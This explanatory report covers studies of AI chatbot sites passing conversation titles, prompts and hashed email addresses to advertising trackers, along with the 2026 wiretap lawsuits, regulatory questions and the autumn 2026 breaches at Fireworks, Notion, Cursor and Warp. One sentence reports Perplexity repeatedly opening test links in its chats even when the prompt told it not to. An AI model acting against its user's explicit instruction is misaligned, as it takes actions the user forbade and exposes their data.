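Trackers usually recognise a returning browser by a cookie, which lets them add each new conversation title to the same profile. The profile need not contain a name, but an email address can supply one.

Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. Eight of these sent the email address and the title or prompt to the same company. Writesonic and You.com sent them in the same request. Four others sent them in separate requests that shared a cookie or another identifier. For the last two, Kimi and PolyBuzz, the researchers found no direct link between the requests, although the recipient might have been able to match them by IP address.

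The other five chatbots made it harder to connect the email address with the title. ChatGPT, Character.AI and QuillBot sent the email address to one company and the title to another. Genspark and Grok did not send the email address to any tracker in these tests. All eight specialised services that leaked content also sent the email address to a third party, and in seven cases the same company received both.

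Cornelißen (2026) points out in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that many sites hash the email address before sending it, but without a secret key, so an advertising company can still match the hash to addresses it already has. Meta has the addresses of many Facebook and Instagram users, and a match identifies the account as reliably as the address itself would.

A hashed address also identifies a person across websites. Jazlan and colleagues found that SeaArt sent one to TikTok and Perplexity sent one to Singular, a marketing analytics firm. Either recipient could connect the person's use of the chatbot with their visits to any other site that had sent it the same hash.

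Suppose Dana uses Writesonic, a writing assistant, to draft a letter to the hospital. The researchers' results suggest how her request could end up in a profile with her name on it:

1. Dana creates an account with her personal email address, which a script on the page can copy.
2. She types, "Help me ask my hospital to keep my job open while I recover from surgery." Clarity copies the prompt from the text box.
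3. Writesonic titles the chat "Job protection during surgery recovery". Meta's script reads the title element, and Google Analytics reads document.title.
4. The scripts send reports to their companies. At least one request contains both the conversation and her email address, in plain or hashed form.
5. A recipient compares the address with those of its own users. If Dana has a Facebook account under the same address, Meta can add the title of the chat to what it knows about her.

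The researchers used test accounts to record the kinds of transfer in the first four steps. The recipient could take the fifth step, but no one outside the company can see whether it does.

Six companies received both the email address and content from Writesonic: Google, Meta, Microsoft, ByteDance, Unify and Mixpanel. The list that thieves stole from Mixpanel in November 2025 contained OpenAI users' contact details but nothing about their chats. Data like Writesonic's would also have let a phisher mention the subject of a chat. There is no public evidence that either of Mixpanel's breaches involved Writesonic's users.

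### Refusing cookies, using an app and sharing links

Bekos and colleagues measured everything from the eastern United States, accepted all cookies, and used only free accounts on the web versions. Their results therefore don't show what happens to paying customers, phone app users, or people in Europe who refuse cookies. They also ran only one session with each type of account. Kimi, ZenoChat, ChatGPT and Manus leaked roughly 12 to 24 times as much when the account had a Gmail address as when it had another address. The difference could be real or due to chance variation between two visits, and the conference's reviewers also worried about the small number of sessions.

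A third team, Aniketh Girish and colleagues at the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, examined some of these questions and published its first results on 4 May 2026, covering ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The team was especially concerned that trackers received links to chats as well as chat titles. The institute's *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* quotes one of the researchers, Narseo Vallina-Rodríguez, as saying that on some services "simply having a link to a conversation can grant access to its content".

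ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, a critique on Substack, argues that the team presented its findings more dramatically than the evidence justified. Of the four services, only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity let a tracker that had received a link open the conversation. A link to an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude chat would not work for anyone else unless the user had shared it. This is a fair criticism of the warning about links, but it does not apply to titles, which reveal the topic even if the recipient can't open the chat.

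*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to nine services, eight of which also had Android apps. All nine used at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine web versions and three of the eight apps passed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots to trackers. According to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026), the researchers ran the tests in Spain in May 2026 and tried ignoring, rejecting and accepting cookies.

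Rijo reports that rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. That figure counts every company the site still contacted, whether or not it received anything about a chat, so it understates how much refusing helped on some services. On Grok, refusing cookies stopped trackers from receiving the titles and links of a user's own chats, according to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026). On Claude, it stopped data from going to Datadog, Meta's tracker and a system that forwarded events to 11 advertising platforms. Intercom still received the chat's web address and the user's email address, because Anthropic classified the cookies from Intercom's support widget as necessary. Le Chat gave users no way to refuse cookies.

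With Claude and Grok, the browser also sent some data to a server that the chatbot company controls, and that server forwarded it to advertising companies. Ad blockers that look for the advertisers' web addresses cannot stop this. Researchers can record what the browser sends to the server, but they cannot see what the server forwards. MacSouverain notes that the Spanish team did not see Claude send a conversation title but could not check everything the server forwarded. The two American studies could have missed the same kind of transfer.

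Cornelißen reports that the team found no consistent difference in tracking between free and paid accounts. The Android apps showed no cookie banner, and users agreed to the tracking by accepting the terms of use. The apps contacted fewer advertising companies than the websites did, but more companies that measure where installations come from and what people do in an app. When someone used Perplexity's Android app without an account, it sent their prompt to Wingify, a company that tests different versions of apps.

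Shared chats revealed the most. When someone opened a shared Grok conversation and accepted cookies, Meta and TikTok received its title and the latest question, and TikTok also received an image of part of the conversation. In the researchers' example, the question was about a biopsy result. Because this depended on the visitor's cookie choice, the person who asked the question could not prevent it by rejecting cookies.

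### Where the studies disagree

The studies often give different results for the same chatbot. The table shows what each found on five of them.

| Chatbot | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat identifier | Title to Meta, email address to Google | Chat identifier to Datadog |
| Claude | Keyword from the prompt, in a title sent to Intercom | No title or prompt | Chat address and email address to Intercom |
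| Gemini | No third parties | No title or prompt | Title to trackers |
| ChatOn | Conversation text to Clarity | Title to Google, Microsoft and Amplitude | Not tested |
| SeaArt | Conversation text to Clarity | No title or prompt | Not tested |

The findings on Gemini differ mostly because the teams defined "third party" differently. The Spanish team counted Google's advertising and analytics services as third parties even on Google's own chatbot, while the American teams did not. The American definition is reasonable for a study of data going to outside companies, but the Spanish figure is more useful to anyone who might object to their question reaching an advertising system, whoever owns it.

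The two studies' results for ChatOn probably differ partly because they recorded different numbers of interactions. Bekos and colleagues found that ChatOn sent titles only when the user went back to an existing chat, while Jazlan and colleagues stopped recording after the first answer.

That does not explain why only Jazlan and colleagues saw conversation text leaving SeaArt and ChatOn. They unpacked compressed data before searching it, a step that Bekos and colleagues do not describe. If Clarity's recordings were compressed, searching them for the exact prompt without unpacking them first would have found nothing. SeaArt and ChatOn might also have changed their settings in the weeks between the studies.

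The results for Claude could have a similar explanation. Jazlan and colleagues searched for single words such as "pregnancy", while Bekos and colleagues searched for the whole title or prompt. Searching for the whole text produces fewer accidental matches but can miss a shortened or reworded title. Claude might also have stopped sending titles to Intercom by May, since the Spanish team did not see this either.

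These results can go out of date quickly. Bekos and colleagues saw ChatGPT sending titles in their first round of tests, but OpenAI had removed the trackers responsible by the time they began the second round with the modified browser. The Spanish team was also testing in May, so even a few days' difference could have changed what it found.

Because of these disagreements, it is unwise to rank chatbots by how much they leak or to treat any one company's result as current. The wider finding is less in doubt. Three teams with different prompts and methods all found trackers receiving information about people's conversations, and the reason is visible in the log of what each script read. A list of the companies that a site allows to run code is much weaker evidence of leaking. Claude's site listed 56 outside domains, among the most in the study, yet Bekos and colleagues did not observe it leaking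 a title or prompt.

### What the companies disclosed and changed

All 20 privacy policies that Jazlan and colleagues read say the company may use people's data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support. Eight do not name the third parties the researchers observed. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark name some recipients but leave out Microsoft Clarity, the one that received the text of conversations, so a user who read the list could be more misled than one who had seen no list. Claude and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were better at naming the recipients and describing what they received.

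A privacy policy can name the recipient of data without explaining what it receives. Bekos and colleagues found policies that described trackers as collecting page views, clicks and visit length. None acknowledged that a page view on a chatbot site can contain a summary of the user's question. Several said the company did not sell or share data for targeted advertising, although advertising trackers on its site were collecting titles or prompts. The researchers think some companies may not have realised what the trackers collected. This is plausible because the leak requires no special settings, but a company can check by opening a few chats and inspecting its own traffic.

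Some companies responded. Before submitting their paper, Bekos and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers that collected conversation titles. TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings after the researchers notified it. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the findings to the appropriate staff, while Genspark and ChatOn only acknowledged the message.

The reasons for the larger companies' changes are less clear. Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta on 3 April 2026, before any of these studies came out, and Cornelißen suggests a US lawsuit may have been the reason. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, but the Spanish researchers do not say their work caused it. In April, they told xAI about their findings on Grok, and they had received no answer by the time of their September manuscript. Grok's chat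 links were still public by default on 10 September.

None of the studies shows what Google, Meta or any other recipient did with the data. A company might use a title to choose ads, keep it in a log that nobody reads or discard it on arrival. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that the Spanish team has no evidence that recipients read the conversations.

The team planted test links in Grok conversations and recorded 70 visits to them from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days, according to Cornelißen. It is unclear from the visits who or what opened the links. Grok's own systems could have done so, since Perplexity repeatedly opened test links in its chats even when the prompt told it not to. The visits could also have come from anyone else who had obtained the chats.

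Dana could look up the trackers on a chatbot's site and even record them collecting her title, but she still could not tell whether the title had affected the ads she saw. The recipients' internal records might show this, and people suing OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers may be able to obtain them through the courts.

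## 2026: lawsuits and regulators on chatbot tracking

Between 31 March and 14 May 2026, users filed four proposed class actions over trackers on chatbot sites, one against Perplexity, two against OpenAI and one against xAI. In a proposed class action, one person sues on behalf of many others and later asks the court to recognise the group. The plaintiffs argue that using trackers to collect chats breaks laws written against telephone tapping. Two of the suits ended within weeks, and no ruling on the privacy claims in the other two had been reported by early December.

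### The four lawsuits

David Noel, a Utah man who had asked Perplexity about his taxes, his investments and his family's finances, sued the company, initially as John Doe. According to Batt (2026), in *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*, his complaint of 31 March alleged that trackers sent Meta and Google complete transcripts of users' chats, along with email and IP addresses, even in Perplexity's Incognito mode, which it called a "sham". Perplexity told Redwood City Pulse that it had not been served with such a suit and could not verify the claims. Noel withdrew the case on 1 May, before any court had tested the allegations, and PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) notes that he could file it again.

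Saje Lim sued OpenAI in San Francisco's federal district on 5 May. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) calls the case one of the first of its kind in federal court. Lim reportedly withdrew it on 13 May but kept the right to sue again. The source for the withdrawal and its terms is weak, because *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query* (p4sc4l, 2026) is an analysis written by ChatGPT.

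That same day, Amargo Couture of San Diego sued OpenAI with very similar claims. She says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances throughout 2025 and 2026, in the browser she used for Facebook and Google. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by her lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, relies on a recording of a test in which someone asked ChatGPT who won the Super Bowl in 2005. It does not reproduce any of her chats. In the test, ChatGPT titled the chat "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", and the browser sent Meta that title with a cookie containing the user's Facebook ID. PPC Land (2026) dates the recording to 28 April and reports that Google received the title too.

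The recording is good evidence that ChatGPT's site sent titles to Meta, and Bekos and colleagues measured the same transfer in May. They saw Google receive email addresses but not titles, so the claim about Google has less support. The complaint also alleges that Meta and Google immediately add what they receive to their advertising data, but its only evidence for this is the companies' general descriptions of their products.

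In July, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Couture amended her complaint before Judge Marilyn Huff ruled, and OpenAI filed a new motion on 19 August. Huff tentatively set a hearing for 2 November (Drecksler, 2026, *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*).

Austin Skaggs sued xAI on 14 May over Grok, alleging that Google, Meta and TikTok received the web addresses of chats and that anyone with an address could read the whole conversation. In August, the court refused to move the case to Texas, for reasons that could also weaken xAI's defence on consent.

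A later suit concerns human readers rather than trackers. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that in September, two ChatGPT users accused OpenAI of letting "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent.

### How wiretap law applies to a tracker

The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act forbids intercepting the contents of an electronic message, but normally allows it if one party to the conversation agrees. OpenAI is a party to every ChatGPT conversation and chose to install the trackers, so its agreement might seem to end the federal claim.

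Couture responds by invoking an exception for interceptions made to commit a crime or a civil wrong. She says the purpose here was to violate California's privacy laws. OpenAI can reply that its purpose was to measure its advertising, and that the exception would mean little if the interception itself could count as the crime or civil wrong. Couture's lawyers cite two earlier federal rulings in support, in cases against Google and Walgreens, according to PPC Land.

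The California Invasion of Privacy Act is more useful to plaintiffs because it requires every party's consent. It forbids reading a message's contents while the message is in transit, or while it is being sent or received in California, and it forbids helping someone else do so. A company cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, so Couture accuses OpenAI of helping Meta and Google. Under a second section, which covers confidential communications, she has to show that users could reasonably expect privacy.

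OpenAI could argue that Meta and Google were tools it used to keep its own records, not eavesdroppers. Some judges treat a tracker company as an extension of the website unless it uses the data for its own purposes, while others ask only whether it is capable of doing so. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in a case about an AI system that took pizza orders, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

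The choice of test could matter a great deal for chatbots. Google and Meta both run advertising businesses that could use conversation titles, whether or not they did. Couture could meet the capability test without seeing the companies' internal records, unless OpenAI's contracts barred the companies from using the data.

### A prompt, a title, an identifier and a hashed email address

Federal law defines a message's contents as information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". In a 2014 case involving the games company Zynga, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a person's Facebook ID and the address of the page they were viewing were not contents, but added that an address containing search terms might be. The table applies these principles to the four kinds of data that chatbot sites sent to trackers. No court has yet ruled on any of the four in a chatbot tracking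 case.

| Item | Is it contents? | What the two sides could argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim prompt | Almost certainly | Whether the tracker read it in transit, and whether the user agreed |
| Generated title | Probably, if it reveals what the user asked | Whether a summary written by the service is part of the user's message |
| Chat identifier | Probably not by itself | Whether an address that opens the whole chat is different |
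| Hashed email address | No | Whether it links the contents to a named person |

The prompt is the easiest case. You.com put a user's question in the page address, which the Zynga court had warned about. Microsoft Clarity sometimes copied a prompt from the text box before the chatbot had replied, which makes it hard to argue that the message had already been delivered.

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a managing director at the IAPP, noted in a comment that PPC Land quotes that an ordinary page title exists before the visitor arrives, whereas a chatbot writes a title in response to what the user says. He also wondered whether OpenAI instructs its software to keep health details and other sensitive matters out of titles. The title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" doesn't answer that question, because the conversation it describes wasn't about anything sensitive.

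The timing may cause Couture more trouble. ChatGPT can write a title only after the prompt has reached OpenAI, so a tracker that reads the title has not caught the prompt on its way there. Her lawyers could answer that the title is a message from OpenAI to the user, and that the tracker copied it as the browser received it. California's wording about messages being sent or received gives this argument some support. The argument is weaker when a user reopens an old chat and the tracker reports its title again months later.

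A chat identifier resembles the page address in the Zynga case because it usually contains no words from the conversation. *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok* (2026) describes the suit's argument that an identifier should count for more when it lets the recipient open the conversation. The argument is reasonable, but a court might want proof that the recipient opened the link. ChatGPT's ordinary chat links do not work for strangers, so the argument would not help Couture.

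A hashed email address can identify the user who asked a question, though it doesn't reveal the question. In the complaint, Couture alleges that Google can "decrypt" the hashes. This is technically wrong, but Google can match them to addresses it already has. Couture makes a stronger point by quoting the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which has warned companies for years that hashing does not make data anonymous.

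California's restrictions on pen registers may give plaintiffs another way to sue over data other than the contents of communications. Pen registers are devices that record whom someone communicates with but not what they say, and some judges have applied the restrictions to web trackers. Mondaq's *Meta Pixel Case Survives Motion to Dismiss* describes a case in which Meta argued that plaintiffs could not call its tracker both a wiretap and a pen register, but the court let both claims continue. Couture's original complaint did not include a pen register claim.

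### What courts have decided about ordinary websites

Courts have accepted for years that California's wiretap law covers the internet. In 2020, a federal appeals court revived claims that Facebook had collected browsing history through code on other companies' sites. In January 2026, Judge Illston let federal and California claims proceed against OpenX, an advertising technology company, according to National Law Review's *Cross Site Tracking Survives* (2026).

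A June ruling about the pharmacy company Express Scripts is closer to the chatbot cases. Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that Meta's tracker had intercepted a customer's health information in transit. But when deciding whether to dismiss a suit, judges assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so these rulings show that such suits can proceed, not that the companies broke the law.

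In August 2025, a jury found that Meta had violated the California act by collecting sensitive health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app, without their consent. The verdict is encouraging for Couture because it also concerned a tool that another company had built into its product. However, Flo asked about a known set of health topics, while a chatbot's users may ask about anything, so the sensitivity of what Meta received could vary from chat to chat.

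### Consent, proof and harm

OpenAI's main defence is that users consented. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes its argument that users agreed to terms under which their information, "including their prompts, may be disclosed to third parties". According to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026), OpenAI also says that Couture accepted Facebook's and Google's terms, which describe the companies' data collection, and that her suit misrepresents common analytics tools as eavesdropping devices.

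The defence depends on the policy's wording when Couture was using ChatGPT. Drecksler reports that OpenAI relies on language about vendors and service providers, which makes no exception for health or financial topics. But OpenAI's current policy treats marketing partners separately from service providers, and PPC Land says OpenAI first disclosed sharing with them on 30 April 2026. If Meta received titles as a marketing partner, the older language may not cover it. Couture also points out in her amended complaint that OpenAI has promoted ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally", which she says encourages people to tell it things they would normally save for a doctor or close friend.

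Batt argues that California requires informed, affirmative consent, and that clicking "I agree" on a general privacy policy might not be enough. A cookie banner is better evidence of consent if trackers stay off until the user chooses, but a banner that mentions only "analytics" does not tell Dana that an advertising company will receive the subject of her chat. In the pharmacy case, Mealey's *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026) reports that consent did not defeat the claims about health information at this early stage, although the judge dismissed part of the federal claim.

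Users must also have agreed to the policy. In the Grok case, xAI wanted to enforce a clause sending disputes to Texas. Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that Skaggs had never accepted the terms, because xAI had put the notice in small grey and white type at the bottom of a black page, well away from the buttons (PPC Land, *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*, 2026). In *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman calls the design clearly deficient and easy to fix. Freeman's ruling did not address consent to tracking, but xAI will find it harder to rely on a privacy policy presented in the same notice.

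Companies can also argue that a plaintiff has not shown what the tracker collected. According to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, a federal judge dismissed a suit about Gemini's access to Google users' email and chats for giving too few specifics but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. Couture's recording makes her complaint more specific, but she may eventually need evidence about her own chats, which Meta's and Google's logs could provide if they still exist.

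Lack of harm can defeat a case even when the tracking is proven. In 2025, the federal appeals court held that a woman could not sue over Clarity's recording of her visit to a pet supplies website, because nothing it captured was private or embarrassing enough to injure her. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that Meta won a more recent case, about its tracker on the California DMV's website, for a similar reason. A lawsuit over the tracking of Dana's question about losing her job during an illness would have a much better chance than one over a question about the Super Bowl, which would probably fail.

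A user who passes the test does not have to prove a financial loss. California allows the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages. The federal act allows the greater of $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation. At one California violation each, a million users could claim $5 billion. If a court counted every chat separately, one person with 100 chats could claim $500,000. Companies fight such cases hard because of these potential totals, but the totals are not forecasts. Users had different cookie settings and logins, which could make it difficult to treat them as one class.

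### Regulators in the United States and Europe

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation or finding of wrongdoing, and the reported requests do not single out trackers.

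The FTC could still pursue some chatbot companies for deceptive practices, because their privacy policies denied the kind of sharing that Bekos and colleagues observed. In a similar case in 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' health information with Facebook and other advertising companies despite promising to keep it private. The data included hashed email addresses, and the FTC said BetterHelp knew Facebook could match them to its own users.

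European law can apply even when a tracker doesn't receive the contents of a message. The General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, so a chat identifier or hashed email address can qualify if the recipient can link it to someone. A company needs a legal basis to share such data, and if the data reveals a person's health, religion, politics or sex life, the company must also meet a stricter condition, usually explicit consent. A separate rule requires consent before a website stores or reads information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested.

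The EU's Court of Justice has applied these rules to ordinary trackers. In 2019, it held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its site shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did afterwards. In 2023, it held that Meta handled sensitive data if it linked a user's account to visits to other websites that revealed information such as the user's health or sexual orientation. The stricter rule covered a whole batch of data if its sensitive items could not be separated from the ordinary ones. A chatbot's stream of titles is likely to be such a mixture, so a company would find it hard to justify sending the stream to an advertiser without explicit consent.

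A regulator could begin with Le Chat, which gave users no way to refuse cookies, or with Claude's help widget, whose cookies are scarcely needed for users who never open it. The annulled decision by Italy's Garante against OpenAI offers little guidance because it was not about trackers.

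## Autumn 2026: agent traces and chats stolen from suppliers

In October 2026, hackers broke into a series of AI developer platforms, companies that host models or run software for people building AI products. Read and McCarthy (2026), writing for the security firm Wiz in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine breached platforms by 30 October, starting with Fireworks AI. In early November they added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack, bringing the total to 12. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported another breach at WorkOS. No single flaw connects the attacks. In every case with a public report, the attackers searched for environment variables, settings in which software often stores its API keys. They were most interested in keys to AI models, which thieves can resell. Fireworks, Warp and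 OpenCode saw signs that a "swarm" of AI agents had attacked them. Another of the platforms, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach.

Some of these platforms also held records of how people used AI, or keys to such records. Through Fireworks, attackers obtained chats from Notion, which makes workplace software, and agent traces from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. Warp, which makes a similar tool for programmers, said an attack on one of its vendors had exposed agent traces and telemetry.

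### Two break-ins at Fireworks

Fireworks runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, for companies that don't want to operate the hardware themselves. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that it has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It first announced the breach on 9 October and said it had seen no sign that account or model data had leaked. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's later notice, says the intruder had read keys that a few customers had stored in evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs a task.

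The second break-in began on 23 October, when attackers got into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they moved to those machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day. Across the two incidents, the attackers reached billing addresses, invoices and usage records, but not card numbers, which Fireworks does not store. They also got keys, parts of datasets and unfinished models belonging to a small number of customers.

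Fireworks told customers about the wider theft on 9 November, a month after its first, more reassuring announcement. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) describes the message as a notice of a breach. Customers could have vetted Fireworks carefully and still known nothing about the cloud provider that let the attackers in.

### The chats behind Notion's Insights

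Notion used Fireworks partly for a feature called Insights, which shows administrators how their staff use Notion's AI assistant. Notion stored people's chats and had models at Fireworks sort them into categories. Fireworks needed the text of the chats to do this, whereas Mixpanel could have measured visits to OpenAI's site without names or email addresses.

According to the timeline in Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on the evening of 2 November that attackers had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks said that the attackers might have accessed customer data. It confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion contacted affected customers the next day.

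Notion does not say which break-in exposed the chats. The second is more likely because it gave the attackers access to more customer data. If so, the thieves could have had the chats for 16 days before Notion warned anyone. Notion acted quickly on what it knew, but its deletion came 11 days after that break-in and could only prevent another theft.

The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared accounts in which teams keep their documents. A workspace can belong to one person or a large company, so the percentage is a poor guide to the number of people affected. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that the stolen data included material customers had volunteered for Notion's training experiments.

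Notion called the chats "unattributable" for the vast majority of affected workspaces, meaning that no label showed who wrote them or which workspace they came from. The transcripts also left out the results of tool calls, such as searches the assistant had run. This was a useful precaution, because those results can contain whole documents. But the transcripts did include the assistant's answers, which may quote the documents they discuss.

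Notion could still work out whose chats the thieves had taken. According to Cornelißen, the owner of an affected workspace can download a list of the members involved, with the number of affected items for each. Notion presumably matched the stolen chats with its own copies, which a thief would not have. "Unattributable" therefore fairly describes the missing labels, but the experiments on unlabelled text show why it is too strong for the chats themselves.

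Reviewing the stolen chats could also expose them to the user's employer. Owners who have verified their company's web domain can download the affected text with possible credentials marked. If Dana had asked Notion's assistant to help explain her illness to the personnel office, the hospital could read the chat while checking for leaked passwords. Owners without a verified domain can send members a link to review their own data, which is better for members' privacy. Cornelißen cites comments on the forum Hacker News that members received no automatic notice, so some may never learn that the breach affected them.

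By 17 November, Notion had reported in a later notice that the breach had exposed API keys for other companies' services, according to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026). Customers had probably pasted the keys into Notion's assistant, since Notion had already advised those affected to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted there. The exposed keys made the breach look more serious because a thief can use a key without knowing who pasted it, and the key's format often shows which service it opens.

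### A promise of zero retention and a stored file

Notion says its contract barred Fireworks from keeping these chats. On its help page, which Cornelißen quotes, Notion says it learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". An endpoint is an address where software sends a particular kind of request.

EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* reports a possible explanation from Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, who said that batch processing depends on stored files. In an ordinary request, a customer sends one piece of text and waits for the reply, while in a batch job the customer uploads a file that may contain thousands of pieces for the supplier to process in the background. The file has to stay on the supplier's machines at least until the job is finished.

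Fireworks has an account-wide setting for zero data retention, which is off by default. Turning it on blocks new batch jobs and file uploads that need storage, but customers must delete earlier uploads themselves. Qiao said that OpenAI, Amazon and Google treat batch files similarly.

Batch jobs are typically used for tasks like sorting many old chats, so Notion may have uploaded the chats as files that nobody later deleted. Neither company's published statements establish this. If so, Fireworks promised zero retention for a service that could not work without retention. Fireworks should not have agreed to that term, and Notion could have found the problem by running a test job and looking for the file the next day.

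Fireworks also says that its inference service, which runs models on customers' requests, keeps nothing by default, and that it has no evidence that prompts or responses leaked from the service. That can be true even though thieves took Notion's chats, if the chats were in uploaded files. For Notion's users, the stolen text is the same whether it came from those files or from the inference service.

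Notion made a similar promise to its Enterprise customers, telling them that most of the models it uses keep nothing after generating a response. Cornelißen points out that this promise applied to requests to model providers and did not cover features such as Insights, for which Notion itself had to store chats. A customer who read only the promise could reasonably have thought that no one was keeping their chats.

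### From Cursor's traces to a malicious extension

Notion's chats were on Fireworks' systems, but Cursor's traces were in Cursor's own storage, in a bucket it shared with Fireworks. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes how an attacker got from that key to Cursor's users.

The attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and used it to copy data from the bucket. Fireworks had read-only access, so the attacker could not alter the traces. Most of the traces dated from 2025. They came from people who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor had permission to train models on them. Cursor says the theft exposed traces from fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode.

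A few of the traces contained API credentials that Cursor had failed to redact. They belonged to fewer than 0.01% of customers, but they let the attacker into some of the online tools Cursor uses to run its business. Cursor does not explain how credentials from coding sessions could give access to its own tools. Perhaps its employees also use Cursor, and some of their sessions were in the bucket.

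Inside those tools, the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, contact details, usage figures and summaries of some people's conversations with coding agents. The attacker also found credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. These are further examples of usage data stored where users would not think to look. A programmer who had kept a password from the agent might still have emailed it to support when reporting a fault.

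Then, on 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons for the editor. The cache normally holds copies from a public registry called Open VSX, which never contained the malicious version, so inspecting the original there would not have revealed the tampering.

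Cursor's *Security notice* says the altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The extension collected details such as the computer's name, the username and the names of environment variables. It also authorized the attacker's key for remote login to the computer and tried to open a connection the attacker could use to log in. The attacker had labelled the key "svc-telemetry", presumably to make it look like part of routine usage reporting.

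The remote login would have failed on most computers because the malicious code contained mistakes and lacked administrator rights. The extension still sent details to the attacker and installed scripts that kept running after the user removed it. At most 5,000 users downloaded the affected versions. The attacker could probably control far fewer computers than that, but a more competent attacker might have gained access to thousands of programmers' machines.

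Cursor's first notice named one malicious version of the extension, and its November update named two. Users with the other version might at first have thought they were safe, although Cursor said it would contact affected users directly. Cursor also asked the services that had issued the exposed credentials to cancel them. This is better than relying on warnings, because it works even if users never read them.

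Cursor found no effect on its official app updates, customers' code repositories, or the prompts and code of people using Privacy Mode. It last saw attacker activity on 1 November and blocked that attempt. Privacy Mode protected its users from this theft by keeping their sessions out of the shared store.

### What Warp left unclear

Warp began as a terminal, a program for typing commands to a computer, and now also lets programmers direct AI agents. Its chief executive, Zach Lloyd, said the company learned on 23 October of an attack on "a vendor in Warp's infrastructure". According to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026), Lloyd said Warp detected the attack within hours and estimated that it might have affected roughly 1% of users. Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users, so 1% would be about 8,000 people.

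The company said the exposed data included agent traces and telemetry, but it did not say whether these contained source code, prompts or credentials, so the 1% figure is hard to interpret. Most of those 8,000 people would have little to worry about if the records contained only times, error codes and tool names, but some users might need to replace every password on their computers if the records included everything the agents had read and run.

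Warp's users have reason to assume the worse case, because a terminal displays the commands people type and the output of those commands, and both can contain credentials. *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Warp brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and law enforcement but withheld technical details. Withholding the method of attack can help an investigation, but telling users which kinds of data were in the records probably would not have harmed one.

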